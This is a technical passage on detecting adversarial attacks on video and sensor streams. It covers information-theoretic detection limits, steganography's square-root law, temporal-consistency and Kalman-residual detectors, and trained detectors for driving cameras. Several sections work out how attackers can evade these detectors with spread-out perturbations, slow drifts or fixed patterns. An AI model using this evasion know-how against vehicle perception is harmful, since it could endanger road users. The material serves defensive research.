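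Both papers mostly assume that the detector knows the correlations. Enikeeva and colleagues leave open whether having to estimate them would raise the limit. This matters in practice for a camera, because frames are unlikely to be correlated in the same way on an empty motorway as in city traffic.

### A limit on every detector

Each result so far applies to a particular statistic, but the KL divergence limits what any statistic can detect. For a nominal distribution P and a perturbed distribution Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over data drawn from P. If P is N(0,1) and Q is N(d,1), the log ratio at a score s is d²/2 − ds. The average of s under P is zero, so the divergence is d²/2.

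If the frames are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its frames. The log turns the product into a sum, so the divergences add up:

D = n d²/2

Both 64-frame attacks have a divergence of 8, since 4²/2 = 8 and 64 × 0.5²/2 = 8. As Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Illusory Attacks*, any test with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β must satisfy

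α log(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/β) ≤ D

An attacker who wants to stay hidden must therefore keep D small. To attack more frames without increasing D, the attacker must keep n d² constant, so d must shrink as 1/√n. If d = 1/√n, D stays at 0.5, and by the bound no test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch more than 42% of such attacks. The bound is loose in the Gaussian model, where the best test catches 9%, but it holds for scores of any distribution.

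An attack spread over more frames can still cause a larger total error, even though the error in each frame is smaller. If the system under attack adds up its errors, and each one is proportional to 1/√n, the total after n frames is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

| Length of attack at 20 frames a second | Frames | Shift per frame | Sum of the shifts | Best possible detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
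| 3.2 seconds | 64 | 0.125 | 8 | 9% |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 0.029 | 35 | 9% |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 0.0037 | 268 | 9% |

A car that estimates its position by adding up its frame-to-frame motion, without outside correction, would accumulate error in this way. It would also accumulate its own noise. The sum of n independent N(0,1) errors has a standard deviation of √n, which equals the attacker's total, so if the score and the position estimate have the same noise, a hidden attack does about as much harm as one standard deviation of ordinary drift. The danger is greater when the score is noisier than the system it protects, for instance because the score varies with scenery that doesn't affect the position estimate. A system in which the influence of old frames fades is safer, because its error levels off while the attacker still has to keep shrinking d.

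### The same problem in hidden messages

Researchers in steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files such as photographs, reached this result earlier. The sender makes small changes to many pixels or many images, and an opponent, called the Warden, tries to tell whether any of the files carries a message. Under the square-root law, the amount one can hide securely is "asymptotically proportional to the square root of the space" available (Ker, 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*).

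The same arithmetic explains this. A message that affects m of n pixels, chosen at random, changes each pixel with probability m/n. When m/n is small, the divergence per pixel is proportional to (m/n)², so the total over n pixels is proportional to m²/n. If m grows faster than √n, some detector can be as accurate as the Warden likes, and if m grows more slowly, every detector approaches guesswork. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to pixels that depend on their neighbours, so the square root does not require independent pixels. Correlation changes the constant in front of it, as it did for the bump.

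Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, tested the pooling of scores on 14,000 photographs. A sender had to hide a message filling a share B of the total capacity of N images, and could fill a few images completely or put a little in each. Detection began to work, but poorly, with 10 images at B = 1%, 100 at 0.3% and 1,000 at 0.1%. NB² is close to 0.001 in each case, as the square-root law predicts. With more images than that, false alarms fell very fast.

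Ker also found that the sender's best strategy depends on how the Warden pools the scores. If the Warden counts positive scores, the sender should fill as few images as possible. If the Warden averages the scores, the allocation makes no difference. If the Warden uses a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the scores fit a mixture of clean and altered images than clean images alone, the sender should spread a very small message thinly and concentrate a larger one.

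The average behaves differently here from the sum in the 64-frame example because the budgets differ. Ker's sender has a fixed total to hide, so the shifts always add up to the same amount. An attacker with an L2 budget gets a larger total by spreading the perturbation across frames (32 instead of 4 in the example), and this increase shows up in the sum.

The square-root law has exceptions. If the altered files have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, the divergence is zero and the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. *Illusory Attacks* applies that idea to the observations of a decision-making agent. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because some models of hiding allow linear growth. The disagreement seems to be about which models are realistic.

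Dworetzky and Fridrich measured an exception to the square-root law. Their sender puts most of the message into images that the detector barely reacts to. When sender and Warden used the same detector, the message hidden in n images grew as fast as n^0.85, so 100 times as many images could hold 50 times as much, compared with ten times under the square-root law. Using a different detector from the Warden's usually lowered the exponent, but it stayed between 0.62 and 0.83 as long as both sides used neural networks. When the sender relied greedily on the weakest of the four detectors, the only one that was not a neural network, the exponent fell to between 0.13 and 0.40 against a Warden with any of the others, below the square-root law's 0.5. An attacker on video might gain a similar advantage by concentrating the perturbation in dark or cluttered frames, if the frame score hardly responds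 to perturbations there.

### An unknown start time

The 64-frame calculation also applies only when the attack fills the window exactly. If it starts halfway through one window and ends halfway through the next, each window's normalised sum moves by 2 instead of 4. The detector then catches the attack in at least one of the two windows 61% of the time, down from 95%.

Small changes are harder to detect in a long stream because each additional window is another chance for a false alarm. An hour of driving contains 1,125 windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window means about 11 false alarms an hour. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in the whole hour to 1%, the designer has to raise the threshold on the normalised sum from 2.33 to 4.29. The detection rate for the constant shift of 0.5 then falls from 95% to 39%, even when the shift fills one window exactly.

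*Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) proves how much a sender gains by keeping the time of transmission secret. The sender transmits a weak radio signal in one of T time slots, and the listener, who doesn't know which, compares the strongest slot with a threshold. Even when every slot contains only noise, the strongest is well above average, so the listener has to set a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. The sender can then transmit √(log T) times as much as it could if the listener knew the slot.

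The same logarithm appears in the formula of Enikeeva and colleagues for the smallest detectable bump. For a bump that lasts L frames and takes up a share λ of the record, it is about

√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) × √(2 log(1/λ)/L)

For a 64-frame attack somewhere in an hour, this gives a smallest detectable shift of 0.47 if the scores are independent and 2.0 if ρ is 0.9. Correlation is a bigger obstacle than search length. Searching an hour of the stream instead of a minute raises the smallest detectable shift by about half, while increasing ρ from 0 to 0.9 more than quadruples it.

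### Where the model breaks

According to the model, a detector that pools enough frames can find any constant shift, however small. In practice there is a limit, because the mean score of nominal frames is never exactly zero. Suppose that light fog raises every score by 0.1. Over 64 frames, the normalised sum rises by 0.8 and the false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 6%. Over 1,200 frames, the sum rises by 3.5 and the false-alarm rate reaches 87%. Ker had this problem with photographs. The average score was off by only 0.00018 on the main set, but the bias reached 0.005 or more on some other types of image, and the pooled detectors gave many false alarms when they pooled many images. Ker points out that a constant bias is indistinguishable from a message spread thinly over every image. A detector can subtract a known bias, but the bias varied with the source of the images, as it surely would with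 weather and lighting.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed is also optimistic. Ker's scores had heavy tails, meaning that clean images occasionally produced extreme values. In the main experiment, the tails were so heavy that the fitted model had infinite variance. The evidence in the average then grows as about N^0.38 instead of N^0.5, so 100 times as many images improve detection by a factor of 5.7 instead of 10. Scene cuts and potholes could also give frame scores heavy tails. This would weaken a detector based on the maximum score even more than one based on the average, because its threshold has to be higher than every outlier from unattacked frames.

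In the model, the score is also assumed to shift in proportion to the size of the perturbation. A score built on squared differences would instead shift in proportion to the square of the size. When an attacker spreads a fixed L2 budget over 64 frames, each frame's perturbation is 8 times smaller, so such a score shifts 64 times less on each frame. A shift of 4 on one frame becomes a shift of 0.06 on each of 64, and the sum catches only 3% of these attacks, no more than when the perturbation is concentrated in one frame. The 95% in the table is therefore a best case for the sum, and a designer should check how the score responds to small perturbations before relying on that figure.

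### When spreading helps the detector

Spreading an attack over more frames makes it easier to detect when each frame still needs about the same shift, as it does when an attacker wants a car to misread each frame separately. With a shift of 0.5 per frame and independent scores, the normalised sum catches 3% of attacks that last one frame, 37% of those that last 16 and 95% of those that last 64. *USAD* shows a similar rise on real perturbed images. A standard test that compares the average features of a batch with those of clean images detected 59% of attacked batches of 20, 78% of batches of 50 and 91% of batches of 100. The images in a batch are separate photographs, so the gain would probably be smaller for neighbouring frames of one video.

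If frame scores are independent and the attacked frames are known, the detectability of an attack that shifts the scores of n frames by d each is proportional to √n × d. Doubling the number of frames therefore helps the attacker only if it cuts the shift needed per frame by more than a factor of 1.41. In the sparse attacks on recurrent networks, going from 8 perturbed frames to 40 cut the change per pixel by a factor of almost nine, when a factor of 2.2 would have kept detectability the same. If the frame score is proportional to the change per pixel, spreading made that attack about four times harder to detect. Such small changes were enough because the network itself added up the perturbation over time.

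## Checking each frame against its neighbours

The calculations in the last section took the frame scores as given. Many detectors produce them by building a reference for each frame out of the frames around it and measuring how far the real frame departs from that reference. If x̂_t is the reference for frame x_t, the score has the form

s_t = D(g(x_t), g(x̂_t))

where g extracts whatever the designer wants to compare, such as pixels, a label or a list of objects, and D measures the disagreement. If g gives the frame's embedding and D is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, this is the same quantity that Lu and colleagues tried to increase with the temporal term in their attack. Sahu and colleagues left the comparison to a trained network, and found that two consecutive frames were enough for it. The designs below specify the comparison by hand and differ mainly in how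 they build x̂_t.

### Labels that last one frame

The simplest reference is a neighbouring frame itself. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, compared only the labels of neighbouring frames. They took a recurrent action classifier and cut the links that carry its memory forward, so that the label f(n) depends on frame n alone. A frame is an exception if its label differs from those of both neighbours, and the exception index α is the share of exceptions among a video's T frames:

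α = (1/T) × (number of frames with f(n) ≠ f(n−1) and f(n) ≠ f(n+1))

Jia and his co-authors call a video clean if α is below 0.175, sparsely attacked if α is at least 0.175 but below 0.3, and densely attacked if α is 0.3 or more.

A 40-frame video needs seven exceptions to reach the lower threshold. Wei and colleagues found that one perturbed frame could mislead a recurrent network for a whole video, but an attack on one frame adds at most one exception through that frame's own label. An attack that gives a run of frames the same wrong label adds none, because each frame in the run agrees with a neighbour.

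The published results are weaker than the idea suggests. On videos from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of human actions, the 0.175 threshold caught 88% of attacked videos, but only 68% of the videos it flagged had been attacked. The paper describes a test set of 1,000 attacked and 500 clean videos, but not all of its figures are consistent with that mix. At the lowest threshold tried, they would imply 688 false alarms among 500 clean videos. If the set held equal numbers of attacked and clean videos, the 0.175 threshold wrongly flagged about 41% of the clean ones. The upper threshold was also poor at separating dense attacks from sparse ones. About 75% of dense attacks scored above it, but so did about 54% of sparse ones.

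Telling the two types apart matters because they need different repairs. The temporal repair divides a frame into patches, finds the most similar patch in the previous frame for each one, and rebuilds the frame from those matches plus a coarsely rounded correction. The rounding is meant to remove the perturbation. This works only if the previous frame is clean, so for dense attacks Jia and colleagues used a spatial repair, which compresses and reconstructs each frame on its own.

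| Videos and classifier | No repair | Spatial repair | Temporal repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, recurrent network | 78% | 66% | 76% |
| Sparse attack, recurrent network | 31% | 55% | 64% |
| Clean, C3D | 89% | 81% | 88% |
| Dense attack, C3D | 59% | 73% | 59% |

The temporal repair did not help against the dense attack, where it rebuilt perturbed frames from other perturbed frames. On a mixture of clean, sparsely attacked and densely attacked videos, accuracy (the share of videos labelled correctly) was 26% without repair, 44% with the spatial repair on every video, and 48% when the repair depended on the detector's classification. Using the detector therefore added only four points over the spatial repair alone, about as much as one would expect given how often it confuses the classes. Mistaking a clean video for a sparse attack does little harm, since the temporal repair lowers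 accuracy on clean videos by only one or two points.

### Objects that should still be there

A list of detected objects carries more information than one label. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, studied cars that share processed lidar data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Some of the cars may send altered data. The detector pairs objects in the current lidar frame with objects in the previous one if their boxes overlap enough, then computes the Jaccard similarity:

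J = M / (N_t + N_{t−1} − M)

Here N_t is the number of objects in frame t and M is the number of matched pairs. If each frame contains ten objects and nine match, J is 9/11, or 0.82. If only three match, J is 3/17, or 0.18.

Yu and his co-authors measured something close to those two cases in simulated urban, suburban and intersection scenes. Without an attack, similarity between consecutive frames stayed around 0.8, even when a car used only its own lidar. Under three standard attacks on the shared data, it fell to about 0.2 and rarely exceeded 0.3. The attacks seem to have used a new perturbation for every frame, which would make successive lists of objects differ from each other as well as from the real scene.

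The alarm threshold is 0.35. After an alarm, the detector splits the cars into two groups and compares each group's detections with the last ones it accepted as clean. Repeating this over several frames shows which cars never belong to a group that passes. With five cars, the method identified every malicious one, in about four frames or fewer on average, although in one setting it also misclassified 6% of the honest cars as malicious. Any threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 identified all the attackers.

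### Warping earlier frames into place

Two neighbouring frames can also differ because the camera or the scene has moved. Optical flow is an estimate of how far, and in which direction, the content of each pixel has moved between two frames. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, used it to remove the motion before making the comparison. To check frame x_t, their detector takes these steps for each of the k frames before it:

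1. Estimate the optical flow from the earlier frame x_{t−i} to x_t.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow, which makes the result harder for an attacker to predict.
3. Move the pixels of x_{t−i} along the noisy flow. The result is a pseudo frame, which should resemble x_t but takes its pixel values from the earlier frame.
4. Run the model on the pseudo frame and on x_t, and measure how much the outputs disagree.

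A perturbation usually depends on exact pixel values at exact positions, so any perturbation in the earlier frame probably stops working once the pixels have moved. The model then gives roughly the right output on the pseudo frame and the wrong one on x_t.

The measure of disagreement depends on the task. For action recognition, it combines the KL divergences in both directions between the model's outputs on the real and pseudo frames. For object detection, it averages the overlap between each box found in the pseudo frame and the box in the real frame that overlaps it most. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a slight error in the warp shifts a 100-by-80-pixel car 10 pixels sideways, the two boxes share 7,200 pixels and together cover 8,800, so the IoU is 0.82. If an attack also hides a second car in the real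 frame, that car's box in the pseudo frame has no counterpart and scores 0, so the average falls to 0.41.

By the same definition, a ghost object does not lower the score. It adds a box to the real frame, but the average includes only boxes in the pseudo frame, which all still have matches. The measure also ignores class labels, so a pedestrian relabelled as a lamp post would go undetected. The Jaccard similarity used by Yu and colleagues falls when an attack adds objects, because unmatched boxes in either frame increase the denominator.

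AdvIT detected more than 95% of adversarial frames across segmentation (labelling every pixel), human pose estimation, object detection and action recognition. It took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds per decision. The driving camera delivers a frame every 0.05 seconds, so the slowest decisions would put the detector eight frames behind, although newer hardware would presumably reduce the delay.

In the main tests by Xiao and colleagues, the attacks perturbed each frame independently, and the detection AUC was between 0.97 and 1. Detection did not require accurate pseudo frames. Adding ten times as much noise to the flow raised the pseudo frames' error in the segmentation test from 0.088 to 0.16, but every attack was still separable from the clean frames.

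Stronger perturbations were harder to detect. For object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 0.983 when the attacker could change pixels by up to 2 levels out of 255 to 0.835 at 32 levels. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at 32 levels to 0.95. Strong perturbations may be harder to detect because the flow estimate also uses the attacked frame, so they distort the warp. They may also remain effective after the warp moves them.

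The detector did so well on weak perturbations because it compares the model's outputs instead of pixels. If a perturbation makes the model lose a car, it produces as much disagreement between frames at 2 pixel levels as at 32. An attack that accumulates small effects in a recurrent network could be much harder to detect this way, since the output on any one frame might barely change.

A detector can also compare the warped frame with the real one pixel by pixel. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) builds on the finding that attacks distort the estimated flow, so the warped frame no longer matches the real one. Its method adjusts the input until the two frames match again, which also corrects the model's label. The method needs no labelled examples and runs while the model is in use.

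### Changing the order of the frames

A detector could compare a whole clip with a rearranged copy of itself instead of building a reference for one frame. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, found that action classifiers often don't need the order of frames. A single frame showing a horse, a rider and a stable is enough to recognise riding. They took 1,900 videos that four networks all labelled correctly and replaced every frame of each video with a copy of one of its frames. The networks still labelled 62% to 69% of these motionless clips correctly.

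The perturbation depends on frame order much more. Hwang et al. attacked each clip with a separate pattern per frame, capped at 4/255, which cut the accuracy of the I3D network to 0.3%. When they repeated a single attacked frame throughout the clip, accuracy rose to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% they got by repeating a clean frame. Every copy kept the pattern computed for that frame, but all except one were at the wrong position in the clip. The pattern for frame 10 is designed to work with the patterns in frames 9 and 11, and the network applies different weights to different positions in time.

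Their defence uses this difference. It builds a new clip by choosing a random starting point near each position and copying a few consecutive frames from there. It builds ten such clips and combines the network's outputs.

| Network | Clean, shuffled | Attacked | Attacked, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% |
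| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% |

Hwang and colleagues did not build a detector, but the table lets us estimate how well one would work if it raised an alarm whenever shuffling changed a clip's label. All the clean videos started with correct labels, so the false-alarm rate for I3D would be 2.3% per clip. Shuffling corrected the labels of 93.8% of the attacked clips, so the detector would catch at least that many. For X3D, the false-alarm rate would be 9.2%, and the detector would be guaranteed to catch only 35.8% of attacked clips. Perturbations against X3D and ir-CSN still work when moved to a nearby position, so for these networks the defence has to move frames up to 16 places.

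False alarms would probably be more common on ordinary videos, since the test set excluded every clip that was difficult for any of the networks. Actions that can be identified only by their motion are a particular problem. In a small artificial dataset where the direction of movement was the only clue to the label, shuffling the frames cut accuracy to 28.7%, with chance at 12.5%. Videos of a hand sliding right and a hand sliding left contain nearly the same frames in a different order, so shuffling would often change the label of a clean gesture.

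### Predicting the next frame

The detector that Lin and colleagues built for game-playing networks uses a reference that contains no copied pixels. A second network predicts the current frame from the last m frames and the last m actions. The actions matter because the player's own moves change the screen. The game-playing network, or policy, then assigns a probability to each action, once from the real frame and once from the predicted one. The frame score is the L1 distance between the two sets of probabilities:

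s_t = Σ_a |π(a | x_t) − π(a | x̂_t)|

If three possible actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the real frame and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on the predicted one, the score is 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2.

Lin and his co-authors trained a predictor for each of five Atari games on a million frames of play. They then perturbed half the frames at random with three attacks, each limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.003, which is less than one grey level out of 255. Their detector did better than three that examine single images. One of the three used almost the same network to reconstruct the current frame from itself, which suggests the advantage came from using earlier frames and not simply from having a second network. The results cover only attacks that changed the chosen action, so they give little indication of how well the detector catches perturbations that shift the probabilities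 slightly without changing the move.

In another test, the attack continued for 200 consecutive frames, about 13 seconds of play. The score stayed high throughout, even once all the predictor's input frames were perturbed. Lin and colleagues explain that the perturbations were designed to fool the policy and had little effect on the predictor, which kept producing plausible frames.

Prediction accuracy matters more here than in AdvIT. In the game Pong, detection improved steadily as the predictor became more accurate. This may be because a slightly distorted street still looks like a street to a segmentation network, whereas a prediction that misplaces the ball in Pong can by itself change the action. Lin and colleagues expect the method to suit simulators and controlled indoor robots, and consider open environments much harder because the next frame is so uncertain. A car's forward camera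 is probably one of the hard cases.

### Residuals from a physical model

Engineers can often write the equations that govern the next speed, pressure or temperature reading. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state and updates that estimate with each new frame of readings. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) describe how to turn the filter into a detector for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are physical processes under computer control.

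At each step, the filter predicts the state from the previous estimate and any control commands, such as braking. From the predicted state it computes the readings the sensors should give. The residual r is the actual readings minus the predicted ones. On nominal data, r has a mean of zero and a known covariance matrix S, which records how much each sensor's residual varies and how much the residuals vary together. The frame score is

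z = r′ S⁻¹ r

where r′ is r written as a row. If the noise is normally distributed, z follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom on nominal data, where m is the number of sensors. Its mean is m and its variance is 2m. The designer chooses a false-alarm rate, reads the threshold off this distribution, and raises an alarm whenever z exceeds it.

Suppose a car has two speed sensors, each read 20 times a second, and each residual has a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The covariance between them is 0.03, because an error in the predicted speed moves both residuals in the same direction. Inverting S gives

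z = 12.5 r_1² + 12.5 r_2² − 8.33 r_1 r_2

For two sensors and a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, the threshold is 9.21. If the filter predicts 13.9 metres per second and both sensors report 14.5, both residuals are 0.6 and z = 4.5 + 4.5 − 3 = 6, so there is no alarm. If the first sensor reports 14.5 and the second 13.3, the residuals are 0.6 and −0.6 and z = 4.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 12, which raises an alarm. Each reading is two standard deviations from its prediction in both cases, but the second case is more suspicious because a wrong prediction cannot explain why the sensors disagree.

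At this frame rate, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 720 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to an average of one an hour requires raising the threshold to 22.4, and then even the second case goes undetected.

After the test, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residuals. With these numbers, and a model in which the speed varies slightly from frame to frame, the best correction adds a quarter of each residual, so two residuals of 0.6 raise the estimate by 0.3. This keeps the filter accurate on nominal data, but it also lets an attacker's readings influence the next prediction.

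Murguia and Ruths calculate how far an attacker who knows everything about the system can push the estimate while keeping every z at or below the threshold. If errors in the state die out by themselves, the damage levels off at a value proportional to the square root of the threshold. If errors grow by themselves, the damage has no limit. In the speed example, errors neither die out nor grow, and such an attacker could move the estimate by up to 0.37 metres per second in each frame, with no limit on the total. The main argument for the windowed tests discussed later is that a single-step test ignores how many times the residual has already been just under the threshold.

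### When the neighbours are perturbed too

All of these scores depend on the neighbouring frames being clean or carrying perturbations that don't work in the current frame. Most of the experiments met this condition by design, since the attackers computed a separate perturbation for each frame.

Suppose instead that one pattern hides a pedestrian from the driving camera's object detector, and the attacker adds it to every frame from frame 41 on. At frame 41, the pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects, and a comparison with frame 40 can reveal the attack. At frame 42, the pedestrian is missing from both frames' lists, so the lists match. Comparing each frame with the previous five allows a little more time to detect the attack. All five earlier frames are clean at frame 41, four are clean at frame 42, and none are clean from frame 46 on, a quarter of a second after the attack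 began.

Warping gives some protection when the scene is moving, because it shifts the earlier frame's pattern with the scenery, out of alignment with the current frame's pattern. This protection disappears if the car stops or the pattern still works after being shifted. *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues) reports that AdvIT's AUC was only 0.54 to 0.65 against perturbations that vary smoothly over time, compared with at least 0.97 against frame-specific ones.

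Shuffling does not protect against a fixed pattern, because every frame carries the same perturbation d. Hwang and colleagues did not shuffle clips with fixed patterns, but they measured how well such patterns work. A fixed pattern reduced I3D's accuracy to 17.9%, compared with 0.3% for separate patterns, and reduced X3D's to 8.3%. An attacker who uses a fixed pattern to withstand shuffling therefore gives up some success.

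The speed sensors show how the reference absorbs an attack. Suppose an attacker adds the same amount to both sensors, either a constant 0.6 metres per second from the first frame on, or an amount that starts at 0.03 metres per second and grows by 0.03 each frame. The table gives the average effect, in metres per second, on each residual and on the filter's predicted speed.

| Frame of the attack | Constant: residual | Constant: error in predicted speed | Growing: residual | Growing: error in predicted speed |
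| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.525 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.86 |

The constant attack triggers the alarm in its first frame about a third of the time. Its effect on the residual then halves with every frame, and within half a second the filter's estimate has converged on the false speed. The growing attack never shifts the residual by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. It raises the chance of an alarm in any one frame from 1% to 1.1%, and after 3.2 seconds the predicted speed is wrong by almost 7 kilometres an hour. But it leaves a small positive bias in every residual. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) treats this general kind of non-random behaviour in z as a sign of attack. If the attacker could alter only one of the two sensors, the disagreement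 between them would also persist, because the filter's estimate cannot match both.

A slow drift can also pass the object comparison. If an attack shifts the apparent position of a 1.8-metre-wide car sideways by 0.1 metres per frame, the car's boxes in neighbouring frames have an IoU of 0.89, and any ordinary rule would match them. After 20 frames, the car appears two metres from where it started, but the Jaccard similarity has not changed. Yu and colleagues' argument that missing an attack with high similarity is tolerable, because it has not affected perception much, therefore holds for a sudden attack but not for a slow drift. Ju and colleagues' camouflage produces errors that grow in roughly this way.

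One remedy is to stop suspicious frames from becoming references. Yu and colleagues compare each frame with the last detections that passed the test, and assume that the first frame is clean. *ADoPT* (2023), a detector of fake objects in lidar scans, compares individual points over time and handles fake objects that appear in a single frame. The paper suggests extending it to longer attacks by deleting the fake points as soon as the detector finds them and using the cleaned scan as the next reference. Both approaches depend on catching the first perturbed frame, so a drift that passes every test still enters the reference gradually.

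The detector can also compare each frame with an older one. In the speed example, the growing attack changes the reading by 0.03 metres per second from one frame to the next, but by 1.92 over 64 frames. The true speed also changes more over the longer interval, but in the filter's model, its natural variation and the sensor noise together have a standard deviation of about 1 metre per second over 64 frames, so the attack stands out by nearly two standard deviations. On a real road, a driver may change speed by far more than that in three seconds, and in video, a frame from three seconds ago shows a place 44 metres back.

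### Fast motion, cuts and braking

Comparing neighbours also produces false alarms when the scene changes quickly, and even ordinary changes can be enough. Shankar (2021) used unmodified video in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* to show how sensitive image classifiers are to the natural differences between frames. This may be why so many clean videos in the test by Jia and colleagues exceeded a threshold of 0.175, meaning that more than one frame in six had a label unlike either neighbour's.

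If the speed filter's prediction leaves out braking, an emergency stop produces residuals that look like an attack. Braking at 8 metres per second squared lowers the speed by 0.4 metres per second in each frame. The residuals average −0.4 in the first frame, −0.6 in the second, and approach −0.8. At −0.8 they contribute 10.7 to z, which is above the 1% threshold even without noise. Feeding the brake command into the prediction removes most of this shift, as Lin and colleagues do with the player's actions in theirs. The brake command doesn't help with changes that somebody else causes, such as another car pulling out.

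The Jaccard similarity J is fragile when frames contain few objects. With ten objects in each frame, five have to lose their match before J falls below 0.35. With two, losing one match is enough, since J is then 1/3. If the only car in view turns off the road, J drops to 0. A detector on a nearly empty motorway would need a different threshold or a minimum number of objects.

After a scene cut, the new frame shares no content with the earlier ones. Optical flow cannot build the new scene from pixels in the old one, so a detector like AdvIT with five reference frames could give high scores for up to five frames after the cut. Jia and colleagues' rule handles cuts better because it treats a frame as an exception only if its label disagrees with those of the frames on both sides, and at a cut the label changes once and then stays. Waiting for the next frame delays the decision by one frame.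 A car's camera has no edited cuts, but a dropped connection or a sudden change of exposure at the mouth of a tunnel can have the same effect.

For a detector with five reference frames, a scene cut and the start of a constant perturbation can produce the same pattern of up to five high scores followed by low ones. The designer can suppress the alarm at a cut by clearing the references whenever most of the image changes at once. But if an attack begins at that moment, the first new reference is already perturbed, and the detector never has a clean frame to compare it with.

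## Training a classifier on nominal and perturbed sequences

A hand-written comparison can confuse a scene cut with the start of an attack, but a trained detector might learn to tell them apart. The designer supplies labelled examples, and a neural network or other classifier learns which features distinguish nominal sequences from perturbed ones. The choice of examples matters at least as much as the choice of network. Nominal driving is easy to record, but attacks are rare, so perturbed examples must come from attacks the designer runs or from artificial noise that resembles them. Some detectors use no perturbed examples and learn only what nominal data look like.

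### Noise in place of attacks

Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, trained a video detector without using any real attack. Its input is a transition frame, the average of the two neighbouring frames minus the frame itself:

m_t = (x_{t−1} + x_{t+1})/2 − x_t

The result is close to zero where the scene is still, but a perturbation in the middle frame remains and is no longer hidden by the scenery. The nominal examples are transition frames from unaltered videos. For the perturbed examples, Thakur and Li added Gaussian noise to the same transition frames, drawing a new standard deviation between 0.0001 and 0.05 each time. They then trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the two.

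The tests used UCF-101 and two attacks: a sparse attack by Wei and colleagues, which perturbed 9 of 40 frames, and a dense live-stream attack by Li and colleagues, which perturbs every frame. A network trained on ordinary frames instead of transition frames classified 52% of frames correctly against the sparse attack and 51% against the dense one, about the same as guessing. Training on transition frames with a fixed noise level of 0.01 raised accuracy to 80% and 65%, and varying the noise level raised it to 84% and 83%.

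Thakur and Li classify a video as attacked if at least three of its frames are flagged. They chose three by trial, because a lower threshold flagged too many clean videos and a higher one missed too many attacks. This rule classified 92.9% of videos correctly under the sparse attack and 88.3% under the dense one. On Jester, a collection of hand-gesture videos, with 4 of 16 frames perturbed, accuracy was 75.9% for frames and 80.7% for videos.

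The three-frame rule needs a low false-alarm rate per frame. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of clean frames would raise an alarm on 5% of clean 40-frame videos, and one that wrongly flagged 16% would raise an alarm on 97%. Thakur and Li report few false alarms on clean videos, so errors on clean frames must be either much rarer than 16% or concentrated in a few videos. Errors on attacked videos are probably concentrated too. A detector that caught 83% of the frames in every dense attack would almost never flag fewer than three of 40 frames, yet the rule misclassified about 12% of those videos.

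The formula for the transition frame also shows which perturbations the detector can't see:

| Perturbation | What remains in the transition frames |
| --- | --- |
| d on one frame only | −d on that frame, d/2 on each neighbour |
| A separate random pattern on every frame | A random pattern 1.22 times as strong |
| +d and −d on alternate frames | A pattern twice as strong |
| The same d on every frame | Nothing |
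| A pattern that grows by the same amount each frame | Nothing |

A single perturbed frame leaves a trace in three transition frames, just enough to meet the three-frame rule. A fixed pattern that starts partway through a clip leaves a half-strength trace in only two, which is too few. In the lipstick experiment by Li and colleagues, the 16 patterns looked much alike and would mostly have cancelled out. Thakur and Li attacked a different network, and their 83% suggests that their patterns varied more from frame to frame.

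### Attacks on a simulated car

Sahu and colleagues trained their detector on real attacks after testing how much those attacks affect a complete driving system. Besides the ghost objects, they simulated two physical attacks on the cameras. One uses sound waves to disturb the image stabiliser's motion sensors, which blurs the picture, and the other uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips. The attacker has no access to the driving system, and the lidar and other sensors keep working normally. The table gives Transfuser's driving scores.

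| Frames attacked | Blur | Ghost objects, budget 4 | Interference, low severity | Interference, high severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 0.26 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 100 |
| Every 11th | 36.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 21.6 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser covered 65% of the route, collided 11 times and ran three red lights. Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route, and its score fell from 74.2 to 1.5.

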